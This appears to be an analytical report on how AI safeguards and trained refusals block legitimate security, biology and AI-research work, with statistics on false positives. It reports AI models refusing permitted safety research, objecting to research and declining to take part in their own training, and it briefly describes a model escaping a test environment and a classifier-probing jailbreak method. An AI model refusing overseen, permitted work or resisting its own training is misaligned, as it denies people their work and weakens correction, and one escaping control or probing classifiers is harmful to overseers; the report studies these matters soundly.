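Rules about finding flaws were difficult for a different reason. Anthropic wanted Fable 5 to find flaws that other models could find, which it put in the low-risk category, but not flaws that only top experts could find, which it put in the high-risk category. Someone who asks a model to check a program doesn't yet know which kind it contains, if any, so a classifier reading the request would have to guess how hard any flaws would be to find.

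### Complaints about Claude Opus 4.7

Complaints from security researchers predate Fable 5. In early April 2026, the technology site PiunikaWeb reported that Claude Code was refusing exploit development that it had helped with days before. The researcher Tim Becker tried to resume several sessions and got the same error each time. If something earlier in a conversation had counted as a violation, even a simple follow-up message could fail, so researchers had to start over. Under the categories that Anthropic published in July, most of these blocks would count as intended. PiunikaWeb also described a user whose agents failed when they came across security-related content in a codebase, which sounds more like a mistake.

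Later that month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 with stricter filters, and more of the complaints were about work that no published rule forbids. SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints*, a summary of reporting by The Register, counts more than 30 reports in April on Claude Code's public bug tracker. Users said the model had refused prompts in Russian and material for cybersecurity teaching labs. Some users with an exemption for security work found that the system ignored it when they used the API.

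Other complaints came from ordinary programmers. On the forum of Cursor, a code editor that offers Claude among other models, a user reported in the thread *Claude opus 4.7* that requests to change a setting from true to false were blocked. In another thread, *Opus 4.7 is unusable. every request blocked by anthropic usage policy*, a reply said that the error came from Anthropic and that Cursor was seeing "a lot of false positives on legit code". That reply carries more weight than a single user's complaint because Cursor passes on requests from many customers, but Cursor also had an interest in attributing the fault to Anthropic.

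These reports are good evidence of who ran into the filters, but they don't show how often users were blocked. Thirty complaints could come from 30 blocked users who all complained, or from 30,000 of whom one in a thousand did. SC Media notes that complaints had risen sharply since October 2025, which could reflect stricter filters, more users, or users who had learned where to complain. The reports do show that the mistakes had spread well beyond security work, since the filters flagged a changed test setting, which is clearly not dual-use.

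### The wider margin of Fable 5

Fable 5 launched in June with a larger safety margin than any earlier Claude model, and Anthropic widened it within weeks. After outside researchers reported a way around the safeguards, the company trained an additional classifier, which was in place when the model returned on 1 July. Anthropic admitted that the new classifier would flag harmless requests more often "during routine coding and debugging tasks". Debugging is on the benign list, so the company knowingly accepted more errors on work it did not want to restrict. Many of the people affected were programmers with no connection to security.

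Testers had already found frequent blocks in June. A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief said that legitimate security prompts set off the safeguards far more often than Anthropic's figure of roughly 5%. Words such as "CVE", the label for entries in the public catalogue of known flaws, often sent the request to Opus 4.8. The 5% was an average over all users' sessions, so both observations are compatible with it. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports refusals on nearly all of Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions, which also fits the practitioner's account.

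In a contrary result, Compagna (2026), writing for the security company Endor Labs, gave 200 real programming tasks that involved fixing vulnerabilities to Fable 5 and found no safety refusals. This makes a true refusal rate above about 1.5% unlikely. But Compagna ran the model in Claude Code, where a tester looking for refusals could miss fallbacks. The test also took place in the model's first days, before Anthropic added the classifier that interferes with debugging.

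The two results are compatible. Fixing a known flaw is benign under Anthropic's categories, but a set of cybersecurity questions may be mostly dual-use. A block rate for "security work" depends on which tasks the tester chose, much as Fable 5's rate on exam questions depended on what share were about biology.

Anthropic's published refusal rates can mislead for a different reason. The Opus 5 system card lists how often five models refused harmless prompts on sensitive subjects. Fable 5 had the lowest rate through the API, at 0.01%, compared with 0.35% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic ran these tests without the real-time safeguards it uses in its products, so the rates cover the models' trained refusals but not the classifier blocks that security researchers were complaining about.

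### Source code and compiled programs

When Anthropic released Opus 5 on 24 July, it relaxed one rule so that any user can have the model look for vulnerabilities in source code, the readable text that programmers write. The model's classifiers still block the same search in binaries, the files of machine instructions that source code is usually compiled into, which are much harder to interpret. Anthropic reasons that developers have their own source code and need to find its bugs, while attackers more often have only the finished program.

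This rule is easier to apply than the earlier one because a classifier can detect whether a request contains source code or a binary, but can't predict how hard an undiscovered flaw will be to find. The rule is also crude. A company that wants to check software it has bought may have only the binary, and nearly everyone who studies malware is in the same position. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, notes that the rule favours those who share only compiled binaries, since outsiders can't use the model to look for flaws in their products.

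Anthropic's capability tests help explain why it relaxed the rule on finding flaws but kept the one on exploiting them. The first row below comes from a test on roughly 830 entry points into open-source software, where a crash or anything more serious counted as a success. The second comes from 250 attempts to write a working exploit for an old version of the Firefox browser without some of its usual protections. Anthropic ran both tests with the safeguards switched off.

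| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80.0% | 78.7% |
| Wrote a working exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% | 98.0% |

Opus 5 was almost exactly as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but much less reliable at exploiting them. However, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, judged Opus 5 about as capable as Mythos 5 of attacking small, weakly protected networks once it had access to them. Anthropic kept its blocks on penetration testing and exploit writing.

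Anthropic expected the classifiers on Opus 5 to intervene about 85% less often than those on Fable 5, according to SecurityWeek. Thezvi reports a similar drop on a benchmark called FrontierBench, where the share of tasks that triggered a classifier fell from 42% to 5%. Neither figure measures how much security researchers gained. In July, Fable 5 still blocked almost all biology, while Opus 5 had the narrower biology safeguards of Opus 4.8, so some of the drop must come from biologists' and students' requests. Some of the rest comes from the new rule on source code, which reduces interventions by allowing requests that Anthropic used to block on purpose, not by correcting errors.

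The same system card includes a better measurement, because it gives the false-positive rate within the kind of work where the errors occur. Anthropic sampled cyber-related traffic from Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions, such as those fixing known flaws or responding to an incident. Opus 5's classifiers blocked significantly less of this work than Fable 5's.

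The sample still excludes penetration testers' sessions, even when the work is legitimate, because they aren't purely defensive. Opus 4.7's filters had also affected the traffic, and researchers who gave up on Claude in April would be missing from it.

On Anthropic's tests, Opus 5's classifiers caught nearly as many of the harmful examples as Fable 5's, and an automated attacker allowed 400 attempts per session rarely succeeded against either. Much of Fable 5's safety margin therefore seems to have added little protection on these tests, though it is partly meant to stop attacks that nobody has thought to test.

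### Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2

Anthropic applied the rule on source code to Fable 5.1 in September. It reported that the new model's classifiers blocked much less defensive coding than Fable 5's but still more than Opus 5's, and said it had kept a wider safety margin because the new model was better at cyberattacks. The classifiers fired across all of Anthropic's tests of cyber capability. The company concluded that Fable 5.1 performs almost the same as Opus 4.8 on such work, because Opus 4.8 ends up doing it.

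*Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), by the outside evaluator Vals AI, describes refusals on tasks close to biology or cybersecurity as frequent. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, 23 of 267 tasks (8.6%) needed a fallback to an older model. Vals AI scored the system at 85.02% with the fallback answers and 79.03% when it counted them as failures. Those scores correspond to 227 and 211 solved tasks, so the older models solved 16 of the 23. A user who has set up a fallback may hardly notice a block on such tasks. The table above suggests a much larger loss for exploit writing, from a model that succeeds almost every time to one that succeeds about once in eleven attempts.

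Little has changed with Fable 5.2, the current version. On its help page, Anthropic says that the Fable models can assist with routine security tasks but tells users to "expect high fallback rates". Blocked biology requests now go to Opus 5, but blocked cyber requests still go to Opus 4.8, so security researchers fall back to an older model than biologists do. Anthropic gives no reason there, but Opus 5 has nearly the same cyber classifier as Fable and would presumably block many of the same requests.

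The help page also suggests that the cyber classifiers are less accurate than the biology ones, since it includes biology but not cybersecurity among the categories with the lowest false-positive rates. The definitions may be part of the reason. Anthropic's cyber policy formally allows more professional work than its biology policy does, but then blocks much of that work as a safety margin, so more of the blocks count as errors.

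In November, users reported that the newer Opus 5.5 was blocking reverse engineering, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic confirms new Claude Code limits to prevent game cloning*. The limits Anthropic confirmed are on copying games, so these blocks may have nothing to do with its cyber classifiers. A malware analyst who uses the same techniques would still be blocked.

### OpenAI's safeguards

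OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had heard similar complaints from some of its security partners, who found that earlier GPT models sometimes refused dual-use questions, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. In April, the company announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version with fewer restrictions on work such as vulnerability research, for users vetted through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. OpenAI said it wanted to reduce "unnecessary friction" for legitimate security work. Axios does not say how many partners had this problem or how often the models refused, so there is no error rate to compare with Anthropic's figures.

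OpenAI accepted the same point that Anthropic makes about its high-risk category when it offered vetted users a separate model. Refusing a dual-use question may be right when the user is unknown but wrong when a known user asks the same question. The refusals the partners received therefore may not have been mistakes by the standard OpenAI applied to the public.

In a small direct comparison on FrontierBench, the classifiers on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never fired, while those on Opus 5 fired 5% of the time, according to Thezvi. This suggests that OpenAI's safeguards interfere less with that kind of work, but the benchmark consists of legitimate tasks, so it doesn't measure how many attacks they miss. OpenAI isn't more permissive in every field, since GPT-5.5's filter stopped 40% of the routine biology tasks in LatchBio's test.

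### A blocked investigation at Hugging Face

The best-known case of a blocked defender occurred at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026), published by Cisco's security research group Talos, reports that in July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and compromised Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI had removed the model's guardrails for the test. When Hugging Face's staff asked their usual cloud-based model to help with the forensic investigation, it refused. Switching to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, delayed their response.

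Bianco calls this kind of burden the "safety penalty". An analyst whose model refuses to decode malware or explain an exploit has to do the work by hand while the attack continues. Hugging Face could switch models quickly because running open-weight models is part of its business. Most companies would have taken longer.

Bianco doesn't name the model, but if it was Claude, the refusal was probably a false positive by Anthropic's own standard, because incident response is on the company's benign list. Thezvi understood from other reports that it was the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and blamed Hugging Face for not applying to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which exempts vetted users from some blocks. That criticism is reasonable for a company with a permanent security team, but less so for one that discovers during its first serious attack that it needs an exemption, especially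 as Anthropic now aims to answer applications within seven business days.

The case shows that a needless block can occur at a critical moment, but one incident can't establish how often this happens. Bianco advises security teams to monitor how often their models refuse. A team that did so would learn what share of its legitimate requests fail, which can't be determined from complaint counts.

### What a missed attack costs

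The companies' main argument is that a missed attack can do far more damage than a blocked defender suffers. A simple calculation shows how far this argument reaches. Take one type of request, and let *p* be the share that comes from attackers, *H* the harm that an answer to an attacker would add, and *c* the cost of blocking a legitimate user. Blocking every such request costs (1 − p)c on average, and answering every one costs pH. Blocking is therefore the cheaper policy when

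H / c > (1 − p) / p

If one request in 1,000 comes from an attacker, the right-hand side is 999. If a needless block wastes $50 of an analyst's time, blocking is worthwhile once answering an attacker would add about $50,000 of harm. A single successful ransomware attack can easily cost more than that. Because *H* grows with what the model can do, the same calculation justifies a wider margin for a more capable model, as Anthropic chose for Fable 5.1.

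Defenders dispute all three quantities. Becker argued in April that serious attackers use models they host themselves, and that none would reveal a valuable unknown flaw by sending it to Anthropic. If so, *p* is very small for exploit development, and nearly everyone the classifiers stop is a defender. But *p* might not stay small if Anthropic removed the blocks. Attackers may avoid Claude partly because it refuses them, and Anthropic expects a model as good at hacking as Mythos 5 to attract them.

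Bianco replies that a block adds little protection because attackers can choose open-weight models that refuse much less, such as GLM-5.2, or remove a model's safety training themselves. If nine in ten attackers could get equally good help elsewhere, the average added harm would fall by 90%, and the attack in the example would have to cause $500,000 in harm before blocking made sense. In a live incident, a block may also cost many times an analyst's hourly wage.

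Anthropic accepts part of this reasoning. Its July policy treats a flaw as low-risk if other models can find it, because stopping Fable 5 from finding it would protect nobody. In June, the company confirmed that less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could find a set of flaws that Fable 5 had found. For such routine work, the defenders' reply is strong, and the safety margin is hard to justify except as protection against the classifier's errors.

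The reply is weaker for the most advanced exploits. Bianco says that open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning, but Mythos 5 wrote working Firefox exploits ten times as often as Opus 4.8, which was Anthropic's best widely available model only weeks earlier. An attacker who had to settle for a model like Opus 4.8 would be much less able to write such exploits. Anthropic also argues in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* that giving its strongest models first to a small group of organisations gave them time to fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. That benefit lasts only until an unrestricted model catches up, and in the meantime it goes to the defenders Anthropic has chosen.

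## AI researchers and the limit on frontier model development

Fable 5 also launched with a fourth safeguard, which Anthropic left out of its launch announcement but disclosed on page 13 of the model's system card, a 319-page document about its tests and safeguards. It covered requests about "frontier LLM development", meaning building the most advanced large language models. Anthropic's examples were pipelines for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), systems that spread a training run over many machines, and the design of AI chips. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would make the answers less useful without telling the user.

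Anthropic soon replaced this passage, but *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026), an essay a safety researcher posted the day after the launch, quotes the original in full. Anthropic said it could alter the prompt, add a "steering vector" to the model's internal activity to push its behaviour in a chosen direction, or fine-tune a small part of the model. No older model would take over, whereas Opus 4.8 did so for biology and cybersecurity.

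Anthropic wanted to avoid speeding up other developers who might build equally risky models "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but such terms do little to stop the companies most willing to break them. Anthropic was unsure how serious the risk was. In the same system card, it judged the underlying model to be well below its human engineers at AI research and development, and it found no sustained doubling of its own pace of AI progress that it could attribute to AI. A smaller speed-up could still help a competitor, so the limit was partly a precaution.

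### Reading the 0.03% figure

Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, "concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations". AI companies rarely publish how a safeguard's effects are spread among their customers, and Anthropic gave no such breakdown with its figure of under 5% of sessions for Fable 5.

How much the safeguard would affect those customers depends on their share of traffic, which Anthropic didn't give. If they send a share *s* of all traffic and receive all the interventions, the safeguard would affect a share 0.0003 / *s* of their requests.

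| Affected organisations' share of all traffic | Share of their own requests affected |
|---|---|
| 0.03% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 30% |
| 1% | 3% |
| 10% | 0.3% |

The first row is the extreme case, since the organisations can't send less traffic than the safeguard affects. In the second row, they use Claude about as much as the average customer. Companies that build language models probably use it far more, so the lower rows are more likely to apply to an organisation as a whole. The effect would also vary within an organisation. If the safeguard affects 3% of a company's requests, and all of those come from a training team that sends a tenth of the company's requests, it affects 30% of the team's requests.

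The phrase "concentrated in" also allows for some effects elsewhere. If a fifth of the interventions fell on other organisations, the rates in the table would be a fifth lower, and the interventions would affect about 0.006% of everyone else's requests.

The 0.03% includes the interventions that Anthropic wanted, so none of these numbers is a false-positive rate. The safeguard could make no mistakes at all, or it could have a high error rate for a small group. Suppose nine in ten interventions affected work that Anthropic meant to limit, so that mistakes affected 0.003% of traffic. If all the mistakes fell on safety researchers who together send 0.01% of traffic, the safeguard would weaken 30% of their answers.

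### Why alignment researchers expected to be caught

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals that people intend. Much of their work looks like work to make models more capable. Interpretability researchers, who study how a model computes its answers, write code that loads large models onto several chips and records their internal activity. Safety training uses the same fine-tuning software as any other training, but with different examples. Evaluators test for dangerous abilities by running a model on thousands of tasks and scoring the results, which is also how developers check whether a new model has improved.

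A classifier that reads only the code may therefore have little evidence to judge by. Weakening an answer about interpretability would be either a mistake by Anthropic's own standard or part of a safety margin. But some safety researchers build pretraining pipelines to test whether filtering the training data makes a model safer. Anthropic listed pretraining pipelines among its targets, so it may intend to intervene in that work, whatever the researcher's purpose.

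According to *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, nearly everyone in technical safety research relies heavily on coding agents. Its author asked many friends in the field, and almost none could tell whether their work would trigger the safeguard, so they were "extremely hesitant" to use Fable 5. This hesitancy is the best-documented effect on safety research, and the 0.03% figure doesn't include it because researchers who avoid the model send no traffic.

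There is much less evidence of actual mistakes. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, collected complaints about the policy from prominent researchers and policy experts, but none describes a particular weakened answer. Two readers' comments, written after Anthropic had made the safeguard visible, are more specific. One user asked Fable 5 to check and repair doubtful mathematics in a published machine-learning preprint, and was switched to Opus 4.8. Another asked why so little work had followed a 2012 paper on hierarchical reinforcement learning, a method that divides a task into smaller ones, and the question was flagged. Neither user identified the classifier responsible. If it was the frontier development classifier, both blocks look like mistakes, because discussing a published paper is very different from building a training cluster.

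The user with the preprint added that the work from Opus was good, and that only the notice had revealed the switch. A user of the silent version would have had even less chance of finding out. Suppose Fable 5 normally succeeds at 80% of a researcher's tasks and the safeguard lowers this to 70%. The researcher would need to run about 290 tasks with the safeguard and as many without it to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Outsiders couldn't have run this comparison, because they had no version of Fable 5 that they knew to be free of the safeguard.

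### Silent and visible safeguards

Users can't report an error they don't know about. Anthropic has used complaints about needless blocks to improve its earlier classifiers, and the essay's author feared that this feedback would stop. A company that doesn't hear about its mistakes has less information to correct them and less reason to try. It could also widen the scope of a silent safeguard without outsiders noticing, because users who saw worse answers might blame the model.

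People who study AI often test whether a model "sandbags", meaning that it deliberately performs below its ability. The safeguard's silence also complicates these tests. If Fable 5 did unexpectedly badly at designing a training run, an evaluator might not be able to tell whether the cause was the model's own behaviour, a lack of skill or Anthropic's safeguard. Understanding AI reported that critics were already worried that the secrecy would stop academics from benchmarking the model.

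Anthropic defended its original choice by arguing that people can probe a visible safeguard. An attacker who sees a notice knows that the attempt failed, and a program can use that signal to search for wording that works. The UK AI Security Institute had published an attack of this kind, boundary-point jailbreaking, which repeatedly changes a prompt based on whether the classifier flags it. A slightly worse answer is a much weaker signal, because the attacker first has to work out whether it is worse.

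A silent safeguard can also be narrower, because it needs less of a safety margin if attackers can't find out exactly what triggers it. Willison (2026), a blog post, quotes part of Anthropic's explanation, in which the company said that invisible safeguards allowed it to "ship quickly with very few false positives".

The essay's author accepts that silence probably makes jailbreaks harder but asks why Anthropic didn't use it against more dangerous requests. For example, Fable 5 could have pretended to search for security flaws and returned only trivial ones. One commenter doubted that this would work against a state, which could spend a few hours learning to recognise the weakened answers. Another replied that recognising them is hard for someone who has never seen the full-strength version. That reply is persuasive for tasks such as planning a training run, where it may take weeks to find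 out whether advice was good, but weaker for code whose speed anyone can measure in minutes.

A silent safeguard with a 1% false-positive rate can create more work for a legitimate researcher than a visible one with a 5% rate. Suppose that, out of 1,000 harmless requests, a visible safeguard sends 50 to Opus. The researcher knows that the other 950 answers came from Fable 5 at full strength, and can check or redo the 50. If the silent safeguard instead weakens ten answers, the researcher can't tell which ten and may end up checking all 1,000.

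### The reversal

Anthropic changed the policy late on 10 June, the day after the launch. It announced that requests about frontier development would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and that API customers would receive a reason for each refusal. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Fortune. Users could report mistakes through a command in Claude Code, a thumbs-down button in the apps or an appeal form for API requests.

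Anthropic also warned that errors would increase, because visible safeguards are easier to work around and keeping them robust would mean "more false positives while we improve the classifiers". It didn't estimate how many more. In the revised section of the system card, Anthropic replaced the 0.03% and 0.1% figures with a statement that the classifiers should not affect the vast majority of AI development and research. Outsiders now get a notice for each block, but they no longer have a published estimate of how the blocks are distributed.

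Willison welcomed the end of the secrecy but wanted Anthropic to abandon the restriction altogether. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo, wrote in *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers* that the silent manipulation had damaged his trust in Anthropic more than an open restriction would have. After the change, he could test Fable 5 in his own work and see when it was restricted, but he still thought Anthropic should have set up a programme to give academics and non-profit researchers access without the safeguards.

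More accurate classifiers wouldn't settle that disagreement. A team building an open language model for public research is doing frontier development, or something very close to it, and Anthropic may intend to block that work. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own frontier research while withholding that help from others, which would increase the imbalance of power. Anthropic says competitors may lack adequate safeguards. This concern is more plausible for a company that ignores safety than for a university group, but the classifier applies the same limit to both.

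Fable 5.2 still has the safeguard, but Anthropic's examples of what it covers have changed somewhat. Anthropic describes "a narrow set" of tasks that includes distributed training infrastructure, the design of AI chips, and kernels for certain non-standard chips. (A kernel is a low-level program that carries out calculations on a chip.) Pretraining pipelines are no longer listed, but the list isn't complete, so Anthropic may still block requests about them. Blocked requests now go to Opus 5.

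Frontier development is also one of the three categories that, according to Anthropic, had the lowest false-positive rates in September. The increase in errors that the company expected in June may therefore have been temporary, but Anthropic has published no rate for the category or for safety researchers. It plans to consider ways of opening access for dual-use biology and cyberdefence, but mentions no such plan for AI research.

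### When the model itself refuses

Safety researchers can also run into refusals trained into the model itself. Retraining a classifier won't remove them, and a company's count of classifier blocks won't include them. If a classifier diverts 3% of a researcher's requests and the model refuses 15% of the rest, about 17.5% fail, but the company's count includes only the 3%.

The UK AI Security Institute found such refusals while testing whether a model working as a research assistant inside an AI company would sabotage safety research. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) covers tests of Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5. The tests simulated Claude Code being used at Anthropic. A second language model (Sonnet 4.5) played the user and made up the results of the tested model's commands.

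The researchers built each scenario from four choices:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Purpose of the research | Related to safety, such as reducing self-preservation or needless whistle-blowing, or general, such as improving mathematics |
| Activity | For example, writing training data, summarising experiments or choosing a monitor |
| Model being changed | The tested model itself or a different one |
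| Way of working | With a user or alone |

The tests found no sabotage, but Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 frequently refused the safety-related tasks. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 refused much less often. The purpose of the research made the biggest difference, and Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 refused general research much less often than safety research. Overall, it made no difference whether the research would change the model being tested. Letting the models reason before answering slightly reduced refusals by Opus 4.5 but had little effect on Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4.5 sometimes considered refusing, then decided that it was overthinking the task.

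The models sometimes objected to the research itself, for example by arguing that a model should be able to report wrongdoing when it thinks that is appropriate. They also declined to take part in their own training, or to make broad changes to production models without human approval. The last two objections are less clearly errors. An AI company might want a model to ask for approval before it changes its successor's training data, but a researcher who already has that approval would still lose time.

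These results don't show how often ordinary safety work fails. Souly and colleagues chose the safety-related purposes because earlier Claude models had reacted unusually to them. They also told the model playing the user to convince the tested model that the task was against its interests. The simulated user sometimes made harmless tasks sound worse, and in one case turned a request to improve a model's mathematics into a request to make the model solve homework instead of teaching. When the researchers removed this pressure from the general tasks, refusals fell for Sonnet 4.5 but rose slightly for Opus 4.5.

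With reasoning switched on, Sonnet 4.5's output also mentioned a possible test in 36.3% of cases, and Opus 4.5's did in 17.1%. A model may refuse a request it treats as a trick, even if it would do the same work for a real colleague.

Two refusals occurred in the institute's real work rather than in simulations. When a researcher asked Sonnet 4.5 to format text containing descriptions of the test scenarios, it declined to assist with research involving deception. Another researcher asked Claude Code to edit transcripts so that models would mistake a test for real use. Sonnet 4.5 refused until the researcher added a file explaining why the work mattered, and Opus 4.5 refused even with the file. Formatting text is harmless by almost any standard, but people who test models for deception routinely have to write about deception.

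In *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, Kirk, Souly and colleagues tested four later Claude models on 297 scenarios, with the models working through each task alone. Refusal rates were close to zero for the two newest, Claude Mythos Preview and an early version of Opus 4.7. UK AISI calls this an improvement on previous rounds, when refusals by earlier models "arose frequently". Even a model that refused none of the 297 scenarios could have a true refusal rate of about 1% on tasks of that kind. All four models also sometimes completed only part of a task, which a refusal rate doesn't capture.

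The low refusal rates coincide with the launch of Opus 4.7, whose stricter cyber filters drew complaints from security researchers. A model can therefore start refusing one group of experts less often while the classifiers around it block another group more often. The tests of Mythos Preview also provide little evidence about the frontier-development safeguard on Fable 5, which came later and operates separately from the model's own refusals.

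AI models still refuse some requests for experiments on AI systems. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) examined how five models responded to requests for several kinds of experiment, and ranked the experiments by how much a refusal would harm safety research. For the two where a refusal would do the most harm, only Moonshot's Kimi ever refused, less than 1% of the time. Claude refused an experiment involving distress 15% to 17% of the time, and Kimi refused it 13% to 18% of the time.

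When the user said that the distress experiment was not for research, refusal rates rose to 51% for Claude and 55% for Kimi. Mentioning a possible research use made little difference for Claude, apparently because it tended to assume one anyway. Both models considered the purpose of the work, as Sonnet 4.5 did when it read the researcher's file. This helps honest researchers, but anyone can claim to be doing research. The study did not test whether a longer explanation would persuade the models to run the experiments they had refused.

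## Heavy users and long agent sessions

Safeguard errors can also concentrate on people whose work has nothing to do with weapons, hacking or frontier AI, simply because they send a lot of requests. Someone who asks a chatbot three questions a day sends about 1,000 in a year. A programming agent can call the model hundreds of times in a single run, because it calls it again after each file it opens or command it tries.

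### Many small chances of an error

Let *p* be the chance that a safeguard blocks any one harmless request, so that the request gets through with probability 1 − p. If a block on one request makes a block on the next no more likely, all *n* requests get through with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one false positive is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a safeguard errs on 0.1% of requests, someone who sends ten requests has a 1% chance of at least one error, and someone who sends 1,000 has a 63% chance. At an error rate of 0.01%, the chance is about 10% over 1,000 requests and 63% over 10,000.

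Anthropic's second-generation classifiers flagged 0.05% of queries in their trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. If all those flags were errors and fell at random, a user who sent 1,000 requests would have a 39% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once. For 95% of users to send 1,000 requests without a wrong flag, the error rate would have to be about ten times lower, at one in 19,500 requests.

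### What one block costs a long run

Someone chatting with a model usually loses little to a false positive, perhaps one good answer or the time it takes to reword a question. In a long run, the loss depends on what the software does next. In Claude's apps, a conversation stays on Opus after a fallback unless the user switches back. If the user never does, Fable answers request number *k* only if the classifier has blocked none of the first *k* requests, which has probability (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the chance of a false positive on each request. At p = 0.1%, Fable answers 632 of 1,000 requests on average and Opus answers the other 368, although the classifier has made at most one error in the conversation.

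In *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the June launch, Han Heloir Yan imagines a long code migration in which Opus takes over at step 214. In the apps, Opus would also do the steps after that, although Yan treats the switch as the loss of a single step. Users can turn automatic switching off, but a block then pauses the conversation until they reword the message or choose another model. An agent blocked overnight would wait until morning.

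If an API customer has not set up a fallback, a blocked request returns status code 200, which normally means success, and only a field inside the response shows that the model refused. Heloir Yan warns that software that checks only for error codes will miss the refusal, and that an agent could continue as though it had finished the step.

If a block ends the run and the agent has to start again from the beginning, the expected number of requests needed to complete *n* steps is

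((1 − p)⁻ⁿ − 1) / p

At p = 0.1%, a job that restarts from the beginning after every block takes about 1,720 requests on average if it has 1,000 steps, and about 148,000 if it has 5,000. A program that saves its progress and repeats only the blocked step would finish the longer job in about 5,005 requests. Customers can therefore avoid most of the extra requests by writing their software this way, as long as the repeated step gets through.

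### Errors that repeat

Retrying a blocked step often fails because errors in the same conversation are not independent. Agents usually send the conversation so far with each new request, and Claude's classifiers read everything the model reads, including files and search results. A classifier will probably judge a file the same way each time it comes up, whether or not the first judgment was right. So 1,000 requests about one project amount to far fewer than 1,000 separate chances of an error.

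*Claude Code blocked your legitimate work as a "cyber" policy violation?* (2026), a guide by an independent developer, collects complaints of this kind from the weeks before Fable 5's release. One user's session failed after the agent printed a 17,000-line blocklist. Others, like the exploit researchers in April, had to start over after a first block because even the message "ok" failed, and they paid to rebuild the context. The guide gives no error rates, and its developer sells a monthly digest about such problems, but the complaints match Anthropic's warning about repeated fallbacks on the Fable models.

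The guide's explanation is that harmless security terms build up over a session until an innocent message triggers a block. A simpler explanation is that one misjudged item stays in the history. Anthropic advises editing the previous message before retrying and says this often helps. That fits the simpler explanation better, because one edit would do little about hours of accumulated terms. Both could happen. If terms do build up, *p* rises during a session and the formula above understates the risk of a long one.

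At a given average error rate, clustering means that fewer people encounter errors, but each of them encounters more. Suppose 1,000 users each send 1,000 harmless requests, and the safeguard blocks 0.1% of the requests, or 1,000 in total. If the errors are independent, about 632 users get at least one, and only about 2% of users get four or more. If instead the errors all fall on ten users whose code happens to resemble malware, those users get an average of 100 blocks each and the other 990 get none.

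Heavy use alone therefore doesn't make repeated blocks inevitable. Endor Labs saw no refusals in its 200 programming tasks, while other programmers reported repeated blocks. A provider could measure the clustering by comparing the share of heavy users who had no blocks in a month with (1 − p)ⁿ, the share expected if each of a user's n requests had the same independent chance p of being blocked. If far more users than expected had none, the errors must be concentrated on the rest.

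### The same traffic in four units

Companies can count blocks per request, per session, per user or per organisation, and the choice greatly changes the rate. A hypothetical service has 10,000 users in 200 organisations of 50 people each. In a month, 9,900 users each hold 20 short chats of five requests. The other 100, who work in ten of the organisations, each run 20 agent sessions of 500 requests. All the requests are harmless, and the safeguard blocks 0.01% of them, or about 199 out of 1.99 million.

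The first three columns of figures assume independent errors. In the last column, the same 199 blocks all fall on two agent users at one organisation, spread over all 40 of their sessions.

| Share with at least one block | Chat users | Agent users | Everyone | Everyone, if errors cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Sessions | 0.05% | 4.9% | 0.10% | 0.02% |
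| Users | 1.0% | 63% | 1.6% | 0.02% |
| Organisations | 39% (no agent users) | Over 99% (with agent users) | 42% | 0.5% |

If errors are independent, the company could truthfully report that its safeguard affects 0.01% of requests or 42% of organisations. About one agent session in 20 contains a block, but the rate across all sessions is low because short chats make up 99% of them. Agent users send half the requests, so they have much more weight in the rate per request, but that rate doesn't show how often a block interrupts their work.

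In the last column, the rates per session, per user and per organisation all fall, but the number of blocks is the same and two people now have about 100 each. A falling share of affected users can mean that errors have become more concentrated rather than rarer. Readers can tell which has happened only if a company publishes how blocks are distributed across users, such as the number among the worst-affected 1%.

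Anthropic used sessions as the unit for its launch figure of under 5%. Heloir Yan calls this "a chat number" and argues that it hides the exposure of agents, which make many calls in each session. Yan is right if agent sessions are a small share of the total, because even a very high rate among them could then have little effect on the average. But a session rate doesn't always make the safeguard look better than it is. If the rate were also 5% for long agent sessions, an agent would meet far fewer blocks per request than someone chatting.

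Anthropic originally estimated that its limit on frontier AI development would affect 0.03% of traffic, mostly in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If the interventions had fallen at random, any organisation that sent 10,000 requests would have had a 95% chance of at least one. Anthropic evidently expected them to fall repeatedly on the same few customers, which makes sense for a safeguard aimed at one kind of work. Neither percentage gives the number of blocks per user.

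### The Codex update of July 2026

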